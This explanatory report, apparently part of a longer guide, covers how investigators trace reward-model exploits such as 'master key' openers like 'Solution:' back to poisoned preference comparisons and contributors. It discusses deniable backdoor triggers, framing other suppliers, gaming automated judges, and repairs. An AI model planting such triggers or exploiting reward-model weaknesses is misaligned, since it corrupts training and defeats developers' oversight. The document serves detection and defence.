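A contributor can also have a large influence by supplying a lot of one kind of data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, study models that many participants train together without sharing their data. A participant with many pictures of cats makes the model more likely to answer "cat" for any picture, so that participant has a large influence on every picture wrongly labelled "cat". They report that the method of Shan and colleagues and the gradient score that UTrace builds on both work less well on unbalanced data, even when all the data are in one place. Preference data are rarely balanced. For example, one supplier may write most of the responses with headings.

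A control input, such as random noise with the same label as the error, can help separate innocent participants from malicious ones. An innocent participant with many cat images should influence both the error and the control, while a malicious one should mostly influence the error. In tests on one image dataset with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, the method flagged 11% to 13% of the innocent participants without the control and none with it.

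An investigator could do the same with a reward model by calculating each contributor's influence on "Solution" and on a control heading such as "Summary". A contributor who likes headings in general should raise both scores. The tutoring company would still look like an attacker, because it only ever writes "Solution:".

A serious problem with the method of Jia and colleagues is that it flags at least one group of participants even when the error is innocent, as long as some group made the error more likely. The method groups the participants, keeps the groups that made the error more likely, and calculates the ratio of control influence to error influence for each. It then flags every group whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. At least one group always meets this condition, because the ratios can't all be above their own weighted average.

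In tests by Jia and colleagues with a trigger only two pixels wide and two high, the attack almost never worked, so the malicious participants had little to do with the error. The method missed all 20 of them and flagged 10 of the 80 innocent participants. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify malicious participants when the error wasn't an attacker's target. They propose first checking whether every suspect group influences the error and the control about equally, and treating the error as untargeted if so.

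If a method flags somebody whether or not there was an attack, a flag is not evidence of an attack (its likelihood ratio is 1). Before relying on any of these methods, an investigator should run it on several exploits that are almost certainly accidental, such as higher rewards for responses that contain lists, and see how often it produces an equally convincing suspect.

### Removing the group and retraining

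The suspect group's role in the exploit is only a hypothesis until someone retrains the model without that group. The basic design is the same as in the previous comparison of retrained models, with several random seeds and with random groups of the same size serving as controls. Groups chosen by influence need further precautions.

As the "SUDO" results suggested, removing only part of the poison may do nothing. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which a simple attack survived retraining after a random half of the manipulated data was removed, but not after all of it was. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that undetected poison will plant the trigger again during retraining. The linear example shows why, since a random half of the "cf" comparisons would contain about 45 wins and 5 losses, and the bonus would still be log 9. The investigator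 should therefore remove every comparison with the string or a close variant, not just those with the highest influence.

Adding a group of comparisons back can reveal a source of the exploit that removing the group would miss. Suppose two contributors each supplied enough poison to create the exploit. Removing either one's comparisons changes little because the other's are sufficient. If the developer removes everything suspicious and then restores only one contributor's comparisons at a time, the exploit returns in both cases.

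Random groups are also a weak control for a group chosen for its influence. Removing the 200 comparisons that most support a behaviour should weaken it more than removing 200 random ones, even if nobody tampered with the dataset. A larger drop therefore shows that the group matters, but not that the exploit is unusually concentrated. To test for concentration, the investigator can repeat the procedure on a known natural weakness, such as a preference for jargon, by removing the 200 comparisons that most influence it and retraining. If the preference for jargon falls by only a tenth, while "Solution" stops working altogether when its own 200 comparisons are removed, the difference suggests that the "Solution" exploit is unusually concentrated.

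All this is practical for a small reward model. The experiments on length and sycophancy used a single graphics card for training. Retraining a commercial model dozens of times on millions of comparisons would take far more compute.

### From comparisons to contributors

Once retraining has confirmed that a group of comparisons produces the exploit, the investigator can look up where they came from. Suppose the group has 240 comparisons, and 200 of them came through one account that supplied 2% of the dataset, when chance would predict about five. This is strong evidence that the exploit entered through that account, but not that anyone planted it, because a tutoring company with a house style would produce the same pattern by accident.

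The account's other labels are better evidence of whether the preference was accidental. An annotator who likes tidy openings should also favour "Summary" and "Answer", and should have done so from the start. That taste is a weaker explanation if the annotator disagrees with colleagues only on comparisons containing one string, or if their labels changed partway through a contract. As in the tutoring example, the original submissions may show whether the string was already present when the data was delivered.

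The records need to show separately who wrote each response, who labelled it, who merged the files, and which broker, if any, passed the data to the developer, because these may all be different people. If an attacker added the string to good responses, the annotators who chose them did nothing wrong. Shan and colleagues expect traceback to lead either to the source of the poison or to the weak point where it entered, such as a compromised server. A developer can drop a supplier or secure a server without establishing who was to blame.

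Sometimes the training data no longer exist. Rose and colleagues note that contributors may be unavailable by the time someone finds a problem, and that privacy law may require sensitive data to be deleted after training. They propose storing compressed gradients during training, labelled by contributor, so that the developer can score each contributor against an exploit found years later.

| What the developer kept | What an investigator can still do | What is lost |
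|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and contributor records | Count, estimate influence, retrain, identify accounts | Nothing, if the records are accurate |
| Comparisons only | Count, estimate influence, retrain | Who supplied or labelled the examples |
| Compressed gradients by contributor | Score contributors against the exploit | Reading the examples, counting the string, retraining |
| Weights only | Inspect features, compare with other models | All tracing to examples or people |

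Stored gradients are a poor substitute for the text. They might point to the tutoring company, but without the text nobody could check whether its answers all began with "Solution:" or whether the opener appeared only after delivery. The developer also has to choose which points in training to save before knowing what the exploit will be, and Rose and colleagues warn that those points may miss the period when the model learned it.

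## Why does deniability help an attacker, and what does it do to the evidence?

If someone plants a trigger that looks like a house style, an investigation can trace it to the right comparisons and the developer may still conclude it was an accident. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, compare ways of sabotaging encryption and list the properties a saboteur would want in a weakness. One is plausible deniability, the extent to which the weakness could pass for an honest mistake once somebody finds it. They treat this separately from undetectability, which is how hard the weakness is to find. A planted "Solution" would be easy to find but also easy to pass off as an honest mistake.

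### What the attacker gains

Deniability first helps an attacker by discouraging a search for the culprit. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) explains that there are too few investigators for all computer intrusions, so the amount of damage often determines how much effort a case receives, and a lack of obvious damage can end an inquiry before it properly starts. A reward exploit may spoil only one training run. If it also looks like a familiar weakness, the developer has little reason to pay for an investigation.

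If a planted trigger passes for an accident, the attacker may also keep access to the data pipeline. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes this point about software in *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014). A company that discovers an attack will try hard to close the hole, whether it was technical, personnel or procedural, so an attacker who installs a backdoor through a covert channel can expect to lose that channel unless the backdoor looks like an accident.

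Deniability could let an attacker take part in many more rounds of data collection. Suppose, for illustration, that a contributor poisons every round and the developer has a 50% chance of discovering the exploit each time. If the developer excludes the contributor after any discovery, the contributor takes part in two rounds on average. If the developer mistakes nine out of ten discovered exploits for accidents, the average rises to 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20.

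Even when the developer repairs the model, the repair is likely to be narrower if the weakness looks accidental. A developer who believes "Solution" is a natural weakness can add some counterexamples and retrain. One who suspects sabotage also has to check everything else that came through the same account or server. That wider check might catch a second trigger planted by the same route, which could easily survive the retraining alone.

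Finally, deniability puts liability in doubt. A developer who wants compensation from a supplier would normally have to show that the supplier broke the contract or acted carelessly, and the supplier can reply that its tutors have always written that way. The developer has a stake in how it judges this reply, because calling the exploit an accident closes the matter quickly, while blaming a saboteur may look better than admitting to poor testing. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and managers may lean towards the findings their organisation expects.

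### A possible backdoor in Apple's software

In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw in how iPhone software set up encrypted connections. A programmer or a code-merging tool had duplicated the line "goto fail;". The second copy ran even when no check had failed, so the software skipped the remaining checks. Someone between a user and a website could then read the supposedly encrypted traffic.

In *Goto Fail* (2014), Bellovin considered whether the flaw was an accident or sabotage. A cut-and-paste error could easily have duplicated the line. The repeated line was also conspicuous, and Apple published this part of its code, so a professional saboteur would probably have chosen something better hidden. On the other hand, the flaw affected only connections that offered forward secrecy, which keeps traffic private even if an eavesdropper has stolen the website's key. A government that had stolen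 such keys might want exactly this flaw. Bellovin thought an accident more likely but described the cause as unknown.

Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same line of code. He had no idea whether someone had added the flaw on purpose, but wrote that this is exactly how he would do it. One person could have made the change and easily explained it as a mistake. Experts also disagreed about how visible the flaw was. The Register (2014) reported that Adam Langley of Google thought it subtler than Bellovin did, and that two compilers he tried had failed to catch it.

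The disagreement is about what the attacker wants. A conspicuous mistake is evidence of an accident if saboteurs mainly try to avoid discovery, but if they mainly want an excuse after discovery, such a mistake is about as likely from sabotage as from an accident. Profiles of the attacker are also unreliable. In his first post, Bellovin suggested that a deliberate flaw would probably be the work of a high-end attacker. In his second, he ruled out the top intelligence agencies and proposed a moderately capable government. He described this reasoning as highly speculative.

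Schneier expected Apple's own records to be more useful than the code, because a good audit system would show which login had made the change. But the login wouldn't necessarily show whether the change was deliberate. Schneier and colleagues also discuss a flaw in the Debian operating system, where the person responsible is known. From September 2006 to May 2008, a version of the encryption library OpenSSL distributed with Debian drew its random numbers from only 15 bits of unpredictability. That left 2^15 = 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A package maintainer had caused the flaw by removing some lines because his debugging tools flagged them as probable bugs. This explanation makes an accident believable, but Schneier and colleagues point out that he could also have plausibly denied planning the flaw if he had done so.

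### What the attacker gives up

An attacker gives up control to gain deniability. Schneier and colleagues define control as the saboteur's ability to limit who can use a weakness even after it becomes public. Anyone could exploit the Debian flaw, whereas only someone who knows a secret number can exploit the suspected backdoor in Dual EC, a standard method for generating random numbers. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier also depend on secret keys. A trigger that resembles an ordinary opener works for anyone who types it.

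An attacker can lose control of a planted weakness even when exploiting it requires a secret number. According to a technical article by 1Password, a maker of password software, unknown parties altered the version of Dual EC in Juniper's network equipment in 2012. They replaced one of the constants on which the secret depends, presumably with one whose secret they knew. Similarly, if someone plants a weakness in a shared dataset, another contributor may change it.

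If the trigger is an ordinary opener, the developer's own policy may well find the exploit and collapse, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. That would hurt an attacker who wants to use the trigger quietly for months, because a collapse reveals the weakness and usually leads to a repair. A rare code word would probably avoid this, but it is much harder to explain as an accident.

A natural-looking trigger may also disappear when a developer trains a judge to resist natural weaknesses, even if no one suspects an attack. A routine test for master keys could find it too. So deniability is most valuable to an attacker who expects discovery and cares about what happens afterwards. An attacker who needs the exploit to last, or wants to be its only user, has good reason to prefer another kind of trigger.

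### Attackers who plant nothing

An attacker may not need to plant a flaw if it can exploit an accidental one. Fortune (2014) summarized the technology writer John Gruber's five hypotheses about the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple's flaw: the agency did not know about it, knew about it but did not use it, used it, planted it secretly, or had Apple's help. Gruber favoured the third, and Apple denied the last. Under the third hypothesis, the NSA exploited an accident, so evidence that it had read intercepted traffic would not show that it had written the extra line.

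Similarly, a contestant could win a competition graded by an automated judge by submitting the word "Solution". The contestant would have cheated and would have an obvious motive, but investigators would have no poisoned comparisons to trace and no contributor to identify.

Natural weaknesses also reduce the incentive to plant similar ones. If a judge already accepts "Solution", an attacker who wants credit for empty answers gains nothing by poisoning its training data. Planting is therefore a less likely explanation for a common master key in an ordinary judge. It is more plausible if an earlier version of the judge rejected the key and a new batch of data made it work, though ordinary changes in the data could do the same. An attacker who wants something more specific, such as praise for a company, still has a reason to plant a weakness because they can't rely on finding a suitable accidental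 one.

### Attackers who plant evidence

An attacker could also poison the data so that another contributor appears responsible, which is known in intelligence work as a "false flag" operation. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators of intrusions often look at the language in malicious code and the hours at which the attackers worked, although both are easy to fake. A supplier's house style would be even easier to imitate if it were just a word followed by a colon.

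An attacker might also want to frame someone else. A rival supplier might do this so that the developer cancels a competitor's contract, or an employee might do it to divert suspicion. Unlike an attacker who wants deniability, they succeed only if the developer finds the exploit, decides that somebody planted it and blames the wrong person. A test that correctly indicates planting could therefore make a false accusation more likely.

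If all the poisoned comparisons came through one account, that finding barely helps establish whether the account's owner or someone using a stolen password supplied them, because it is about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Login records and the owner's own copies of the files are more useful for this. It also matters who first reported the exploit and whether that person stands to gain.

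The framer might not have to poison anything either. After a natural exploit becomes known, someone with access to the records could add incriminating examples to the archived dataset or change the name attached to real ones. If a trustworthy copy of the training data from before the discovery doesn't contain the incriminating examples, they can't have caused the exploit.

Investigators' prejudices can help an attacker frame someone else. Rid and Buchanan describe a hypothetical in which Saudi investigators identify Shia activists as the attackers and assume, without sufficient evidence, that Iran directed them. A developer could make a similar mistake about a contractor in a rival country, particularly if the evidence points to that contractor's account.

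### What imitation does to the odds

The following calculation shows how much a deniable trigger can weaken the evidence. All its figures are invented. Suppose one exploit in 20 is planted, so the prior odds are 1 to 19, and an investigator makes three findings:

- The exploit fails on reference models with the same base model. This happens with 80% of planted exploits and 20% of accidental ones.
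- Retraining traces the exploit to a small group of comparisons. This happens with 75% of planted exploits and 15% of accidental ones.
- A test of internal features classifies the exploit as planted. This happens with 60% of planted exploits and 20% of accidental ones.

The likelihood ratios are 4, 5 and 3. If the findings are independent, the combined ratio is 60, and the odds become 60 to 19, a probability of 76%.

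But one innocent cause can produce all three findings. An unusual supplier's answers might create an exploit that doesn't appear in models trained on other data, depends on a few comparisons and uses unusual features. Suppose that among exploits that fail on the reference models, retraining traces 80% of the planted ones and 40% of the accidental ones to a small group of comparisons. Suppose also that among the exploits traced this way, the feature test classifies 75% of the planted ones and 50% of the accidental ones as planted. The second and third ratios then fall to 2 and 1.5.

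The table gives the results if the attacker imitates accidents well enough that a planted exploit shows each finding about as often as an accidental one. In the last two columns, each ratio applies to exploits that also show the findings in the rows above.

| | Treated as independent | Allowing for overlap | Attacker imitates accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on reference models | 80/20 = 4 | 80/20 = 4 | 22/20 = 1.1 |
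| Depends on a small group of comparisons | 75/15 = 5 | 80/40 = 2 | 44/40 = 1.1 |
| Feature test classifies it as planted | 60/20 = 3 | 75/50 = 1.5 | 50/50 = 1 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 60 | 12 | 1.21 |
| Probability that it was planted | 76% | 39% | 6% |

The investigator has the same three findings in every column. Ignoring the overlap nearly doubles the calculated probability of planting. If the attacker is good at imitating accidental weaknesses, the findings barely change the original 5%.

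An investigator usually won't know which kind of attacker to expect. If half of planted exploits come from imitators, the combined ratio is the average of 12 and 1.21, or about 6.6, which gives a probability of 26%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about attackers that no test of the model can check.

Imitation also weakens evidence of innocence. Suppose the exploit works on the reference models. Against an ordinary attacker, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, which lowers the probability of planting from 5% to 1.3%. Against an imitator, the ratio is 78/80, and the probability falls only to 4.9%. An investigator who expects imitators therefore can't clear anyone on the basis of natural-looking results.

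To reach a 95% probability from these prior odds, the investigator needs a combined ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. If the model and data give a ratio of 12, the records would have to contribute another factor of about 30. For an imitator, that factor would be nearly 300. Most of the evidence for an accusation would then have to come from logs, original files or testimony.

Rid and Buchanan would object to reaching a verdict with such a calculation. They argue that no formula can fully calculate attribution, and warn that mathematical precision can conceal a lack of insight. Their objection is strong here, since nobody has measured these ratios for reward models. The arithmetic is still useful for finding which assumptions a conclusion depends on, because an investigator who just feels that three findings "add up" also assumes something about their overlap, without stating it.

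### How false accusations accumulate

Suppose a company investigates 1,000 exploits with the same prior odds and accuses someone whenever all three findings are present. With the overlap included, all three appear in 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 48% of planted exploits and 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 4% of accidental ones.

| | Exploits investigated | Accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, ordinary attackers | 50 | 24 |
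| Accidental | 950 | 38 |

About six accusations in ten would be false. If all 50 attackers imitated accidents, the rule would catch only two or three of them, and there would still be 38 false accusations.

Each accidental exploit has a 4% chance of leading to an accusation, so the probability of at least one false accusation after n accidental exploits is 1 − 0.96^n. It reaches 50% after 17 exploits and 87% after 50. The problem gets worse if the company first investigates only suspicious cases and later applies the same tests to everything it finds. If only one exploit in 1,000 is planted in the larger collection, the combined ratio of 12 gives a probability of about 1.2% that a given exploit was planted, and almost everyone accused would be innocent.

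A stricter rule would reduce false accusations but miss more attackers. The company can avoid some of this trade-off by using the three findings to decide which records to examine, and accusing nobody until the records themselves provide evidence.

### Acting without a verdict

Rid and Buchanan observe that almost any police, diplomatic or military response to an offence requires identifying the offender, but a model can be repaired without identifying a culprit.

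A case involving a language model shows how people can respond to harm of unknown origin. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the security of code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The security company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the supposed user and ran each combination five times. The share of programs with vulnerabilities was 19% without a description and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Chance may have contributed to this increase, since the company tested so many descriptions.

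CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine what caused the pattern, which might look like a planted trigger. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It found it more plausible that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given it negative associations with certain groups. It advised companies to test coding assistants in the environment where they would use them, which makes sense under either explanation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classified the case as an incident because of the flawed code, while calling the exact intent speculative.

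Zhao and colleagues developed a repair for master keys that doesn't depend on the cause. They started with the 160,000 graded examples that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM, the judge with the lowest false positive rate in the earlier comparison. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini wrote that solving the problem required finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and checked that none matched the master keys they planned to test.

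They then fine-tuned two new judges on all 180,000 examples. Master-RM-7B has the same base model as Multi-sub RM, so the extra examples are the main known difference between them. The table also shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a public test with human-checked verdicts.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one key on one benchmark | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
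|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM, without the 20,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, with the 20,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B, with the 20,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

Most of the fall in the average came from the original 160,000 examples, but the truncated responses mattered more for the remaining weak spots. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B. Acceptance of a single colon also fell there, from 11.0% to 2.9%, even though the added examples were full sentences.

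Zhao and colleagues didn't try the repair on a judge with a planted trigger. The repair would probably weaken a trigger that resembles an ordinary opening sentence, because the judge would learn to reject such sentences when no answer follows. There is less reason to expect it to remove the effect of a code word like "cf", especially one inside a full response. The researchers also note that they worked only on openers, and that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the answer, might need separate attention.

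A developer can also audit a serious exploit whether or not it is judged to be planted. For example, any exploit serious enough to spoil a training run could lead to a search for other triggers and a review of who can edit the data. The developer could ask every supplier for its original files, so that no one is accused, and set aside suspect comparisons while keeping copies. This takes more work than a patch and will sometimes follow a harmless accident. But it would take away much of what the attacker hoped to gain, because making the trigger look accidental would no longer prevent an audit.

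### Preserving the evidence before the repair

A repair can destroy evidence an investigator needs. If a developer overwrites the judge with a hardened version, nobody can test the original exploit on new prompts or inspect the features that responded to it. Deleting the suspect comparisons also prevents anyone from repeating the original training run.

Before changing anything, the developer should therefore save the deployed weights, the tokenizer and, if the reward model is an LLM judge, the exact grading prompt and settings. The developer should also keep the training comparisons in their original order, the random seeds and any snapshots from training. If a policy exposed the exploit, its responses are worth saving because they show when the pattern first appeared and how quickly it spread. The developer also needs the suppliers' original deliveries and the records of who edited or merged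 the files.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file should produce a different hash, so a hash recorded earlier can show whether someone has since altered the file. The developer should keep the hashes and the saved copies where people with access to the data pipeline can't change them. This also protects an innocent contributor, because it makes it harder to add incriminating examples afterwards. A hash made after the discovery can't reveal earlier tampering, so it's better to record one at the end of every training run.

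The developer should also make these copies before announcing the exploit. Rid and Buchanan report that the people behind Careto, a spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of the security company Kaspersky publishing its findings. A contributor who learns of an investigation could delete drafts and messages just as quickly. The developer may need to copy access logs first, since many systems delete them after a fixed period.

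Copying the files need not delay protection for long. While the developer saves the evidence and trains a new judge, a simple filter can reject blank responses and known master keys before they reach the old judge. The filter doesn't change the old judge's weights, so investigators can still test a saved copy without the filter.
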